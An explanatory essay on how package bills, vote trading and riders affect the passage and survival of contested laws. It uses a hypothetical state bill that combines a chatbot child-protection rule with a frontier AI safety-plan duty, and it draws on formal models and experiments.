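# Package bills, vote trading and riders: what political science says about passing and keeping contested AI rules

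## What package bills, vote trades and riders are

Legislatures often decide several matters with one vote. Members combine separate measures in a single bill, or attach a proposal with little support to one that is likely to pass. They also promise each other support on different bills. Political scientists and legal scholars have studied these practices mainly in budgets and other domestic legislation, but the practices now also matter for laws on artificial intelligence.

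Suppose a state legislator has two proposals. One would require companies that run chatbots to protect the children who use them, and most of her colleagues like it. The other would require the few developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety plan and follow it. Those developers oppose it, and she is unsure it has the votes to pass. If she files two bills, the chatbot rule can advance without waiting for the safety plan requirement to win a majority. If she files one, support for the chatbot rule might help the safety plan requirement pass, or opposition to the requirement might defeat both. The Utah Legislature's HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), combines the two kinds of proposal, with a public safety plan and a child protection plan in adjoining sections.

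Her chatbot rule is a *harm provision*, a rule against a visible injury that AI already causes. A ban on faked intimate images is also a harm provision. Her safety plan requirement is a *frontier duty*, something the law requires of the developers of the most powerful models. Other frontier duties require developers to report dangerous incidents or undergo an outside audit.

### The basic terms

A *standalone bill* contains one measure, which the legislature votes on separately. In the mid-1980s, for example, congressional leaders tried to use a standalone bill to reauthorise the Small Business Administration, which President Reagan wanted to abolish. He promised to veto the bill.

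A *package bill*, which Americans usually call an omnibus bill, combines measures on several subjects for a single vote. An early example from the modern era is the Omnibus Appropriation Act of 1950, which combined the government's general spending bills. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) counts a bill as omnibus only if it is long enough and covers enough policy areas to meet a set threshold. A two-part AI bill might well fall short of that threshold, but members voting on it would face the same all-or-nothing choice.

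*Logrolling* is an exchange of support in which legislators vote for measures they care little about, or dislike, to win votes for measures they do care about. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, by the legal scholar Gilbert, gives the example of several unpopular tax breaks whose backers can pass them all by combining them in one bill on corporate taxation. A legislator can also vote for a colleague's bill now in return for the colleague's vote on a different bill later. This is riskier, because the second bill may never reach the floor or the colleague may break the promise. Legislators who expect to deal with each other for years have some reason to keep their word, but with a single bill both sides deliver their votes at the same time.

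A *rider* is a measure that someone attaches to a bill with enough support to pass without it. In November 2004 an unknown lawmaker or staff member slipped into a huge federal spending bill a clause that would have let two committee chairmen look at any American's tax returns. The Senate majority leader said he did not know who had put it there. (People also use "rider" more loosely, for any addition that strays from a bill's main subject.)

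The bill that carries other measures is called the *vehicle*. It is usually one that must pass, such as a budget or defence bill. In 1981, supporters of American contributions to four international development banks had already failed several times to get the money approved. They attached it to that year's budget reconciliation bill, a required step in the budget process, and Reagan signed the result. A House rule is supposed to keep other kinds of lawmaking out of annual spending bills, as the Congressional Research Service's *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* explains. Congress puts such measures into spending packages anyway, often enough that Reynolds and Hanson (2023) built a study of congressional procedure around them. In the Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences*, Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House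 Rules Committee, compared these bills to the last train out of the station, with everyone trying to get their baggage aboard.

### Logrolls and riders

In both a logroll and a rider, a measure without majority support becomes law as part of a larger bill, and many writers treat the rider as a type of logroll. But a logroll combines measures that would each fail alone, while a rider is a measure that would fail alone and is attached to one that would pass.

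Gilbert illustrates both with small numbers. In his logrolling example, three legislators each love one measure and mildly dislike the other two. The figures below show how much each legislator gains or loses if a measure becomes law, with zero for no change.

| Measure | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +20 | −3 | −2 | fails, 1–2 |
| B | −2 | +20 | −3 | fails, 1–2 |
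| C | −3 | −2 | +20 | fails, 1–2 |
| A, B and C in one bill | +15 | +15 | +15 | passes, 3–0 |

Everyone gains in this example, but that depends on the numbers. Legislators 1 and 2 can do slightly better by leaving C out, which gives them gains of 18 and 17 and Legislator 3 a loss of 5. If A and B hurt Legislator 3 much more (Gilbert tries losses of 20 and 30), the same deal would still pass by two votes to one, but the loss of 50 would exceed the others' joint gain of 35. In every version, the members who strike the bargain are a majority and are better off.

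His rider example has ten legislators. Three sit on the committee that controls both measures; the other seven do not.

| Measure | Each of the 7 other members | Each of the 3 committee members | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5 | +3 | passes, 10–0 |
| B | −4 | +5 | fails, 3–7 |
| A and B in one bill | +1 | +8 | passes, 10–0 |

The seven would much rather have A alone, but if they cannot remove B, they can only choose between a gain of 1 and nothing, so they vote yes. A majority therefore ends up worse off than it would have been with A alone. Nobody has given the seven anything for accepting B, since the committee's members also wanted A and would have sent it to the floor anyway. For Gilbert, the key difference is that a logroll comes from exchange and a rider comes from control over procedure. The tactic would fail if B made each of the seven worse off by 6 instead of 4, because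 they would then vote down the whole bill, including A.

If someone removes B from a logroll that contains only A and B, A loses its majority, so Legislator 1, who wanted A, has good reason to defend B. In the second table, A passes even without B, and seven members are happier with B gone, so the people who want A have no stake in keeping B.

Real bills can be harder to classify. Suppose the committee really will not release A unless the seven accept B. Gilbert classes that as a logroll even though A is popular, because the committee is now giving something up. He also points out that a measure with clear majority support may still need a vote trade to pass, since a committee can hold it back or a minority of senators can filibuster it by refusing to let debate end. Sometimes members put two popular measures in one bill just to save time.

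Any of these could describe the legislator's AI bill. If the chatbot rule would pass alone and the safety plan would not, the plan is a rider, and its opponents will try to remove it. The rule may instead be stuck, for example because a committee chair will not advance it. If the plan's supporters can get it moving in return for help with the plan, the bill is a logroll, and both camps have reason to hold it together. If both measures already have the votes, joining them does little more than save some floor time. Which case applies depends on the votes in her chamber and on who controls the procedure, so polls about which proposal the public likes cannot settle it.

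### Who can keep a package together or split it

In most American legislatures, the full chamber rarely votes on a bill until the committee in charge of the subject sends it on, so the committee's chair and members have much power over what the bill contains when it reaches the floor. They can bargain over its parts, drop one, or add a rider, either openly or in a private drafting session.

Party leaders have more influence than committee chairs over the largest packages in Congress. They decide which measures join the must-pass core, and they sometimes skip the committees, as happened in the Senate with the Omnibus Drug Initiative Act of 1988. They also know what is in the bill when hardly anyone else does. Senator John McCain complained that members could see the 1998 budget package only on the day before the final vote, in pieces scattered around the Republican cloakroom. According to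 Krutz, leaders cannot add measures without limit, because members who feel abused can vote them out of their posts.

Whether members may amend a bill on the floor depends on the procedure used to consider it. Under a closed rule they may not, so the package is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An open rule lets them propose any amendment that the chamber's ordinary procedures permit. Under a structured rule, which falls between the two, members of the US House submit amendments to the Rules Committee, and it picks the ones they may offer. The Congressional Research Service describes this process in *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*. Suspension of the rules, a fast-track procedure, allows no floor amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Amending Process in the House of Representatives*.

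This matters because a House member cannot demand separate votes on the parts of a bill. According to *House Practice*, the U.S. Government Publishing Office's guide to the chamber's procedures, members can demand separate votes on the parts of many amendments, if each part makes sense without the other, but never on the parts of a bill. To separate a frontier duty from a harm provision on the House floor, an opponent needs permission to offer an amendment that strikes the duty, and then a majority for it. Even where the rules permit such an amendment, legislators may not have time to consider it. Gilbert quotes a standard textbook's estimate that it is not unusual for state legislatures to give final approval to 30 to 40 percent of a session's bills in its last week.

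Congress and every state legislature except Nebraska's have two chambers. The second chamber can pass a package whole, remove part of it, or add something the first never considered. When the Senate sends a House bill back with an amendment, the House normally has to vote on the whole amendment, even if it covers several subjects, though the Rules Committee can arrange separate votes. If the two chambers have formally disagreed, House members can get separate votes to reject parts that have nothing to do with the bill. According to Wolfensberger, leaders like omnibus bills partly because these bills avoid long negotiations between the chambers.

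A president has to sign or veto an entire bill. Congressional leaders got the Small Business Administration's reauthorisation past Reagan by putting it into a larger bill that contained things he wanted, which he signed. Gilbert counts 43 governors who can strike single items from a bill, but in all of those states except Washington the power covers only spending bills. Almost anywhere else, a governor who likes the chatbot rule and dislikes the safety plan must accept both or lose both. She can threaten a veto while the bill is still in committee, and if the threat is credible, legislators may split the package before it reaches her.

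Courts can strike down all or part of a package after it becomes law. According to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024), 43 of the 50 states have some version of a *single-subject rule*, a constitutional rule that a bill may deal with only one subject. Congress has no such rule. "One subject" is hard to define, because almost any two measures share a subject if a judge describes it broadly enough. This difficulty is central to both Gilbert's article and *The Single-Subject Rule*. When judges find a violation, some strike down the entire law and others remove only the offending part. *Severability* is the question of whether the rest of a law stands when one part is struck down. A violation can have serious consequences. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out a gunrunning charge because the law behind it, a broad statute against gangs, drugs and other problems, covered more than one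 subject.

### Passage and survival

The legislator with the AI bill faces two questions. The first is *passage*, or whether joining the frontier duty to the harm provision makes the duty more likely to become law. The second is *survival*, or whether the duty lasts once it is law and whether having passed in a package affects that. A later legislature can amend or repeal the duty and leave the chatbot rule alone. The original law may contain a *sunset*, a clause that ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A court may strike the duty down. Congress may also pass a law that overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called *preemption*, even if the state still supports the duty.

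A tactic that helps with either passing or keeping a rule may not help with the other, and may even hurt. For example, a duty passed as a rider becomes law without a majority that wanted it, and its opponents may get another chance to defeat it in a separate vote.

The evidence on passage comes in four main kinds:

- Formal models start from assumed preferences and voting rules and work out when joining measures changes the result. They cannot show how often real legislatures fit the assumptions.
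- Experiments, in laboratories and in surveys, can show that trading or packaging causes people to choose differently, though the participants have much less at stake than a legislator does.
- Bill histories follow large numbers of bills and compare the measures that travelled inside other bills with those that went alone. Leaders choose what to attach, so the two groups may differ from the start.
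- Roll-call studies search recorded votes for the patterns that trades would leave. The promises themselves seldom leave any record.

There is less evidence on whether laws survive than on whether they pass. Statistical studies of enacted laws estimate the *hazard*, the chance that a law still standing at the start of a period is amended or repealed during it, and can show which features are associated with laws lasting longer. Case histories can show who removed part of a package and why, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. AI bills are the most closely related evidence, but they mostly concern passage, because California and New York enacted the first state laws on frontier models only in 2025, as Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reports.

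## Formal models: when joining two measures changes the outcome

Even a very small formal model can show when the legislator's AI bill would pass and when its two parts would come apart.

Suppose her chamber divides into three equal blocs, A, B and C. Each bloc votes together, so any two make a majority. H is the harm provision (her chatbot rule), and F is the frontier duty (her safety plan requirement). The table shows what each bloc gains or loses compared with passing nothing.

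| Law enacted | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Total | Vote against no law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H alone | +2 | +2 | +1 | +5 | passes, 3–0 |
| F alone | +3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | fails, 1–2 |
| H and F in one bill | +5 | +1 | −2 | +4 | passes, 2–1 |

Bloc B likes H more than it dislikes F, so it would vote for a bill containing both over no law. But B and C both prefer H alone to the package, so H alone would beat it by two blocs to one. The package therefore passes only if someone can keep H alone from coming to a vote, usually by controlling a committee or floor amendments.

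With these numbers, the package is worth slightly less to the blocs in total than H alone. If F is worth +5 to A instead of +3, the package's total rises to 6, the highest of the three options. Every vote still has the same result, because A's stronger preference does not give it more votes.

Joining the measures can also defeat the legislator's chatbot rule. If F made B worse off by 3 instead of 1, B and C would vote down the whole package, including H.

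The example uses assumptions common to most of the theory. Each bloc knows what every option is worth to it and votes for the one it prefers. Comparing totals also requires that a gain of 1 mean the same to every bloc, although the vote counts do not depend on this. The most important assumption is that preferences are *separable*, meaning that a bloc's view of one measure does not depend on what happens to the other. In the example, B loses 1 from F whether or not H passes. Separability could easily fail for real AI rules. For instance, if a single office could enforce both measures cheaply, B might lose less from F once H was law.

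### Strong feelings and traded votes

Majority voting counts a member who barely cares about a measure the same as one who cares intensely. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) considered this a serious defect. If one man passionately opposes a measure and another mildly favours it, both could be better off if the first could offer the second something for his vote. Such trades change the result only when a minority cares so much more than the majority that it will give up votes on other issues to win some of the majority over.

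Bloc A is in roughly this position when F is worth 5 to it. B would accept F in return for a favour worth slightly more than 1 to B, and A would still gain from the trade if doing the favour left it almost 5 worse off. But A cannot trade its vote on H, because B and C can pass H without it. A would have to find some other measure that B wants and cannot pass without help.

Buchanan and Tullock also described how trading can lead to waste. They imagined a township of 100 farmers who vote on repairs to local roads, one road at a time, and share the cost through a property tax. Only four or five farmers depend on any one road, so a proposal to repair it fails if it is considered on its own. If they trade votes, the farmers on each road can put together a majority of 51. Each farmer then weighs only the cost of the repairs he has agreed to support, but the 49 taxpayers outside his bargain help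 pay for them. Since everyone bargains this way, the township spends more on roads than the farmers along them would think sensible.

These bargains are also fragile. If 51 farmers band together to exploit the other 49, the 49 can form a new majority by winning over two of the 51, perhaps by promising them very good maintenance.

In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) examine Tullock's stronger claim that vote trading would lead to the *Condorcet winner*, the outcome that a majority prefers to each of the others, whenever one exists. In the AI example this is H alone, which beats having no law 3–0 and beats both F alone and the package 2–1. But the chamber would reach H alone without trading, by voting on each measure separately. When preferences are separable, separate votes always produce the Condorcet winner if there is one.

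### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Two people who trade votes can both gain while a third person loses. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that these losses can add up until everybody is worse off, including the traders. Its example has three voters and six proposals, all of which would pass without trading.

Voter 1 gains 3 from each of the first two proposals, X and Y. Voter 2 gains 2 from X and loses 4 from Y, while voter 3 loses 4 from X and gains 2 from Y. Voters 2 and 3 can therefore agree to vote down both. This makes each of them 2 better off and leaves voter 1 worse off by 6. The other four proposals allow the same kind of deal between voters 1 and 2 (on W and Z) and between voters 1 and 3 (on T and V). The table shows each voter's total from all the proposals that still pass.

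| After this trade | Proposals still passing | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trades | X, Y, W, Z, T, V | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 defeat X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 defeat W and Z | T, V | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 defeat T and V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade helped the two voters who made it, but the three trades together wiped out everyone's gain. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, while systematic trading may leave everybody worse off.

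The result depends on who can bargain with whom. In the example, only two voters trade at a time, they always keep their word, and they do not consider what the next pair will do. If all three could negotiate together, they would agree to return to the start. Casella and Macé report a more recent proof that, when groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a point where no group wants to trade again and no other outcome would be better for everyone. Other sequences may never end. Even when voters look ahead along the whole chain of trades, there may be no stable point.

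None of these trades is possible in the AI example. A voter gives something up for another's vote only if that vote changes a result, and H passes 3–0, so no single bloc can change that result. If the three blocs can trade freely but nobody controls the agenda, they end up with H alone.

### Splitting the package on the floor

A package that reaches the floor intact may still be divided there. Kadane (1972), in *On Division of the Question*, analysed a rule that splits any amendment with several changes into separate votes. He assumed that preferences are separable and that members vote for what they prefer, without making deals or anticipating how others will vote. If the chair applies the rule automatically, the only outcomes safe from further amendment are those in which each measure goes the way its own majority wants. From any other starting point, a series of successful amendments leads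 to such an outcome.

The AI bill package includes F, which B and C oppose. Their view of F does not depend on H, so they vote for an amendment that strikes F from the package. After that, no amendment to H can win, because all three blocs want H. A closed rule would keep F in the package by barring the amendment that strikes it.

Voting on proposals separately can leave members worse off than voting on them together. Kadane gives an example with three proposals, each of which would tax a different one of three voters a dollar and give thirty cents to each of the other two. Each proposal passes 2–1, and once all three have passed, every voter is forty cents poorer. In a single vote on all three, the voters would have rejected the package and avoided the loss.

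Kadane then listed nine states that put constitutional revisions to their voters in the late 1960s. Five states submitted all their revisions as one package, and voters rejected all five packages. The other four split theirs into a total of 37 parts, and voters approved 35. Kadane's explanation is that most voters wanted a more modern constitution, but each change had a few fierce opponents, and a single vote united them against the whole package.

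Nine states is a small sample, and the ones that chose a single package may have proposed more controversial changes. Still, something similar could happen to an AI bill if chatbot companies object to one part and frontier developers to the other. Each group might fail to stop a separate bill on its own, but together they might defeat a combined one.

### Vote trades and voting cycles

The AI example works differently if H also lacks a majority. Suppose the other values stay the same but A and C each lose 1 if H passes, perhaps because both represent districts with chatbot companies.

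| Law enacted | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Vote against no law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H alone | −1 | +2 | −1 | fails, 1–2 |
| F alone | +3 | −1 | −3 | fails, 1–2 |
| H and F in one bill | +2 | +1 | −4 | passes, 2–1 |

A and B can now make a real deal, since each wants a measure it cannot pass without the other's vote. Together they form a majority that prefers the package to no law. But another majority (B and C) prefers H alone to the package, and a third (A and C) prefers no law to H alone. Whatever the chamber chooses, a majority prefers something else, which economists call a *voting cycle*.

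Peter Bernholz and Thomas Schwartz were among several scholars who discovered in the 1970s that, when voters' preferences are separable, logrolling occurs only where majority preferences form a cycle. *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, Miller's survey of their work, sets out the argument. With separable preferences, only the outcome of separate votes can beat every alternative. A logroll happens when a majority prefers some package to that outcome. Nothing then beats every alternative, so majority preferences must form a cycle. Tullock had instead expected logrolling to make such cycles disappear.

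Miller notes, however, that in a larger chamber two members can make a small trade that benefits them and a few others but leaves a majority worse off, even without a cycle. Koehler had claimed in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that the conditions for vote trading and for cycles are always the same. Miller found that this holds for three members voting on two bills, but not in general.

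The argument can also fail when preferences are not separable. For example, F might leave B worse off by 1 on its own but better off by 1 when H is also law, because the same office can then enforce both. With the other values as they were originally, the package is worth 3 to B, against 2 for H alone. A and B both prefer the package, so it wins even if the chamber can vote on H separately. A practical link like this would help F much more than being in the same bill as H.

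### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

Without such a link, A needs someone to control the agenda. In the standard model of this power, which the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out in 1978, an agency wants as large a budget as possible and can put a single figure to the voters. The voters must accept it or fall back on a fixed alternative. The worse the alternative is for them, the larger the budget they will accept.

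Suppose A can make an offer like this and can also choose how strict F is. If doubling the duty's strictness doubles its effect, B would lose 2 from the stricter duty, which is what it gains from H. A can therefore demand a duty almost twice as strict as the original, and B will still vote yes.

A has this power only because the alternative is no chatbot rule. If H is already law, for example because it passed in an earlier session, B gains nothing from a package that includes it, and F fails by two blocs to one, just as it would alone.

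B must also believe that A would let H die. A wants H too, so if B votes the package down while there is still time for another bill, A's best choice is to offer H alone. The model rules this out by assuming that A can make only one offer. Real legislatures come closest to this in the last days of a session, when there may be no time for a second bill.

An agenda setter who can also divide measures has still more power. Casella and Macé describe an example by Câmara and Eguia in which three voters each have a different favourite measure. Each voter gains 3 from that measure and loses 2 from each of the others. All three measures fail in separate votes. Voters would also unanimously reject them as a single package, which would leave each voter 1 worse off. But the setter can cut each measure in half and write three bills, each containing halves of two different measures. Each bill gives two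 voters a gain of 0.5, so it passes. Once all three have passed, every measure is law in full, which is the same outcome as the rejected package. A setter could try this with frontier duties by splitting safety plans, incident reports and audits across different bills.

Casella and Macé conclude in their review that vote trading is typically inefficient. Models in which it reliably improves on simple majority voting need strong assumptions, and laboratory tests support only part of the theory. They are more hopeful about rules that let each voter use fewer votes on one issue and more on another, without trading. In the AI example, the package passes whether it reduces the total (when F is worth 3 to A) or raises it (when F is worth 5), so the fact that F passed in a package is not evidence for or against its being worth having.

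### What happens after enactment

Suppose the original package has passed, so H and F are both law. A bill to repeal both would fail, because A and B would lose from it. A bill to repeal only F would pass, because B would gain 1 and C would gain 3, and they would outvote A even if F were worth 5 to it. The majority that preferred H alone before the package passed still does. Passing F together with H does not protect F from repeal unless its supporters can also keep a separate repeal bill from coming to a vote.

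A logroll offers slightly more protection against repeal. In the version where neither measure can pass alone, B and C could repeal F, but A and C could then repeal H. B would end up with nothing, whereas it could have kept its gain of 1 by leaving F in place. In the original example, A can't make this threat because B and C would vote to keep H.

Carrubba and Volden, whose model Casella and Macé summarise, studied threats like this among legislators who vote on each other's measures over successive periods. In their model, members keep supporting their colleagues' measures if they care enough about losing future support for their own.

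Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, doubted that reputation and the prospect of future deals were enough to enforce vote trades. One legislature usually cannot bind the next, whose members may have different incentives and may amend, abolish or ignore what their predecessors agreed. Most models of vote trading leave this out because they include no future sessions. Those models suit dams and bridges, where members all receive their projects at about the same time.

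Weingast and Marshall imagine one group of legislators that wants dams and another that wants services from a regulatory agency. The two groups trade votes, and both measures pass. Once the dams are built, the first group has little reason to keep supporting the agency, but the second group still depends on the agency's work every year.

A frontier duty, such as a safety plan requirement, is like the agency here because it is useful only while it stays in force and someone checks the plans. A chatbot rule also needs continuing enforcement, so its supporters cannot take their gain and abandon the deal as the dam builders can. This helps a logroll between the two camps, because each still has something to lose. But if the chatbot rule has enough support to stand by itself, its supporters no longer need F's supporters.

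Weingast and Marshall argue that the committee system solves the enforcement problem. Wikisum's *Weingast and Marshall the industrial organization of congress* quotes their argument that legislators compete for seats on the committees that matter to them instead of competing for votes. Members who care about AI policy would try to join the committee that handles it, where they could hold back a bill to repeal F, whether F had passed in a package or by itself. The theory assumes that parties place no constraints on individual members, so the committee may protect F less where party leaders can bypass it and put a repeal into a larger bill.

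### Veto points and repeal

A committee, a second chamber and a governor's veto are all *veto points*, places in the process where someone can stop a bill. Veto points make laws harder to pass but also harder to repeal. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson, 2013) modelled both effects together.

His model has two parties, one that wants a law and one that opposes it. After a first election, the supporters can pass the law on their own if they control the whole lawmaking process; otherwise they need the opponents' consent. After a second election, the opponents can repeal the law on their own only if they now control the whole process. The table applies his formulas to a case where each party has an even chance of winning each institution, independently of the others, and the opponents repeal the law whenever they can.

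| Who must agree to a law | Chance that supporters can pass it alone | Chance that it survives the next election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chamber | 50% | 50% |
| Two chambers | 25% | 75% |
| Two chambers and a president | 12.5% | 87.5% |

These are illustrations, not measured survival rates. In practice, the same party often wins several institutions at once, which makes both passage and repeal easier than the table suggests.

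Veto points can even lead to laws that would not otherwise exist. Suppose F is worth 10 to its supporters if it lasts, and passing it takes time and political effort that they value at 6. With one chamber, F has a 50% chance of surviving, so it is worth 5 to them on average and they don't pass it. With two chambers, its chance of surviving rises to 75%, so it is worth 7.5 on average and they pass it if they win both. This assumes that making F acceptable to its opponents would not be worthwhile for its supporters. Stephenson uses this reasoning to explain why a system with many veto points can produce long periods of inaction and then a burst of one-sided laws.

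The supporters may be able to protect the law by softening it, if they can accept a weaker version. Repeal takes time and effort, so the opponents leave a law alone if repealing it would be as much of a burden as living with it. If F places a burden of 8 on its opponents and repeal a burden of 2, concessions worth 6 to them are enough to save it.

H does not work as a concession of this kind because B would keep it after repealing F. H makes up for B's loss from F when B votes on the package, but it gives B no reason to leave F in place later. To help F survive, a concession has to either reduce B's loss from F or provide a benefit that would end if F were repealed. A longer deadline or a narrower definition of the developers covered might reduce the loss, and legal protection for developers who follow their safety plans could be a benefit that ends with F.

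The effort needed to repeal a law matters especially when opposition is mild. B loses only 1 from F, so it would leave F alone if the effort of organising a repeal outweighed that loss. Stephenson says repeal might be easy, because a repeal bill can be a few paragraphs long, or hard, because a law may create groups that depend on it and will fight to keep it.

His analysis does not cover laws with a sunset. With a sunset, the veto points work against F, because its supporters must pass it again and its opponents can block renewal by controlling just one institution. But if H and F expire on the same date, B again faces having no chatbot rule. Whoever controls the agenda then can offer to renew both or neither, and F has the same chance as the first time.

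## Experiments: trading votes in the laboratory and selling packages to the public

Researchers who study a real legislature can't see how much each member cares about each measure, so they can rarely tell whether a trade left anyone better off. In a laboratory, they can set each measure's value to each participant by paying participants according to the result. Other researchers use surveys to test whether the public likes a contested measure better when it comes with a popular one.

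### Trading votes in a committee of five

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the kind of trading between pairs that Riker and Brams had described. They put 85 Columbia University students into committees of five, which decided two or three proposals by majority vote in each round. Each student was for or against each proposal and earned a set amount if their side won. Everyone could see everyone else's positions and amounts.

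Each student started with one vote on each proposal. For three minutes (two when there were only two proposals), any student could offer a vote on one proposal in return for a vote on another. When someone accepted, the student who made the offer saw how the trade would change the results and could confirm or refuse it. A completed trade transferred the votes themselves, so nobody could break a promise. Each trade also added ten seconds to the clock. At the end, the computer cast each vote for the side its holder favoured.

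The table shows the version with two proposals, A and B, and what each student would earn if two particular trades took place.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Student 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position on A | for, 49 | against, 29 | against, 29 | for, 12 | against, 12 | |
| Position on B | for, 12 | against, 12 | against, 49 | for, 29 | for, 49 | |
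| Earnings with no trades (A fails, B passes) | 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 61 | 160 |
| After students 1 and 3 trade (A passes, B fails) | 49 | 12 | 49 | 12 | 0 | 122 |
| After students 2 and 4 also trade (A fails, B passes) | 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 61 | 160 |

Without trading, students 1 and 3 each lose on the proposal they care about most. If student 1 gives student 3 a vote on B in return for a vote on A, both results change and both students earn more. But students 2 and 4 can then trade with each other and restore the original results. After that, no two students can both gain from another trade.

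Casella and Palfrey call a distribution of votes *stable* when no such trade is left. Riker and Brams had suspected that trading could go on forever unless some rule limited it. Casella and Palfrey proved that trading always reaches a stable distribution if only pairs trade and every trade immediately raises both partners' earnings.

The next table shows how the students' trading compared with this theory. The two versions with three proposals used different sets of amounts.

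| | Two proposals | Three proposals, version 1 | Three proposals, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds that ended with stable vote holdings | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that immediately raised both partners' earnings | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| The same share if students had traded at random | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Trades that left both partners better off by the end of the round | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Trades that left both partners worse off by the end of the round | 3% | 12% | 14% |

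Most rounds ended with stable holdings, though stability is easier to reach than it sounds. If one side collects more votes than it needs, a single trade may no longer be enough to change the result. With two proposals, even a random trade has at least a 30 percent chance of making an unstable distribution stable. The students still ended up closer to stability than simulated committees that traded at random. On average, they also gained and lost votes wherever the theory predicted they would.

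The theory did much worse at predicting individual trades. In every version, more than 40 percent of trades changed neither partner's earnings. Students often collected extra votes on the proposals they cared about most, even if their side was already winning or would still lose. Casella and Palfrey suggest this was a precaution against later trades. It did not work well over a whole round, since with three proposals a trade was at least twice as likely to leave both partners worse off at the end as to leave both better off.

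Casella and Palfrey chose amounts for which a committee's total earnings were highest with no trades, so trading could not raise the total in any version. Still, 96 percent of committees made at least one trade. The most common final result was the one they would have reached without trading, even in the version where the predicted trades led to a different result.

This is only weak support for the prediction that free trading would leave the AI example's three blocs with the harm provision alone, since many of the students' trades involved votes that could not change a result. The experiment also did not test a voting cycle, the most promising case for a logroll. All three versions had one outcome that a majority preferred to each of the others, and Casella and Palfrey suggest testing cases without such an outcome. In the published version of the study, Casella and Palfrey (2021) again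 reported good support for the prediction of stability and less for the predicted details of the trading.

### Party leaders and open markets

The outcome of a trade can also depend on who makes it. In *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012) had 197 students at New York University and the California Institute of Technology buy and sell votes for money before a single decision. Each student knew how much winning was worth to them but not to the others.

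In the main comparison, one side had three votes and the other had two. In some groups, five students each held one vote and traded for themselves. In others, two students acted as party leaders, one holding the majority's three votes and the other holding the minority's two.

A minority leader has to pay the majority leader to give up a guaranteed win. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less profit, and in theory the best offer is half of what winning is worth to the minority. The minority therefore wins only if the decision is worth at least twice as much to it as to the majority.

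In theory, when votes are traded in an open market, the member of each side who cares most usually bids for control while everyone else sells, so the size of each side matters too little. Suppose four people would each gain 1 if their side won, and a fifth would gain 2 if they lost. The four have more at stake in total, but the fifth wins two-thirds of the time.

The table gives the predictions for the amounts used in the experiment. In the best possible result, the side with more at stake always wins.

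| | Party leaders | Open market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the minority should win for the best total | 50% | 22.5% |
| How often the theory predicts it will win | 25% | 52.5% |
| Predicted total, as a share of the best possible | 94% | 84.2% |
| Total without trading, as a share of the best possible | 75% | 95% |

The top row differs between the columns because each leader's stake was a single random number, while each side's stake in the open market was the sum of its members' numbers.

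In every session, the minority won too rarely when leaders traded and too often in the open market, as predicted. Compared with no trading, the students earned more in total in every session with leaders and less in every open-market session.

Casella and colleagues suggest that stronger party discipline might reduce vote trading and minority victories. If so, a frontier duty with a few passionate supporters would be less likely to win in a legislature with strong leaders. But each leader in the experiment was one student with no members to satisfy. The students also traded votes for money on a single decision, so the experiment doesn't show what leaders would do when they can trade support across several bills.

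### Adding popular measures to a contested one

Public support for a package is easier to measure than a legislator's private bargain. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) used this method in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* to test whether adding social and economic programmes to climate policy makes it more popular.

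In one experiment, 2,476 Americans each saw three pairs of climate packages, 14,856 packages in all, and were asked which package in each pair they preferred. Each package could include or omit a social programme, an economic programme and a carbon tax. It also stated its effect on household energy costs, its cost to the government and which party sponsored it.

Random selection let the researchers isolate the effect of one part of a package, because packages with affordable housing had, on average, the same taxes, costs and sponsors as packages without it. If people chose 56 percent of the packages with affordable housing and 45 percent of those with no social programme, the housing would have added 11 percentage points. The table shows some of the effects that Bergquist and colleagues found.

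| Feature of the package | Change in how often people chose it, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Household energy costs rise by $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs rise by $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 |

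If these effects simply add up, a job guarantee and affordable housing together would barely offset an energy bill that rises by $55 a month instead of $10.

The effects also differed by party. Health insurance and free tuition made packages more popular with Democrats and less popular with Republicans. Affordable housing and the minimum wage had little effect on Republicans' support, so those policies would be safer additions to a bill that needs votes from both parties.

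People had to choose one package from each pair even if they disliked both. An 11-point effect therefore means that a package did better against its rivals. It doesn't show that a majority would want the package to become law, or that affordable housing made anyone like the climate measures more. Whether people like the climate measures themselves may not matter for passing the package, but it could matter if someone later tries to repeal those measures alone.

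### When an added part loses supporters

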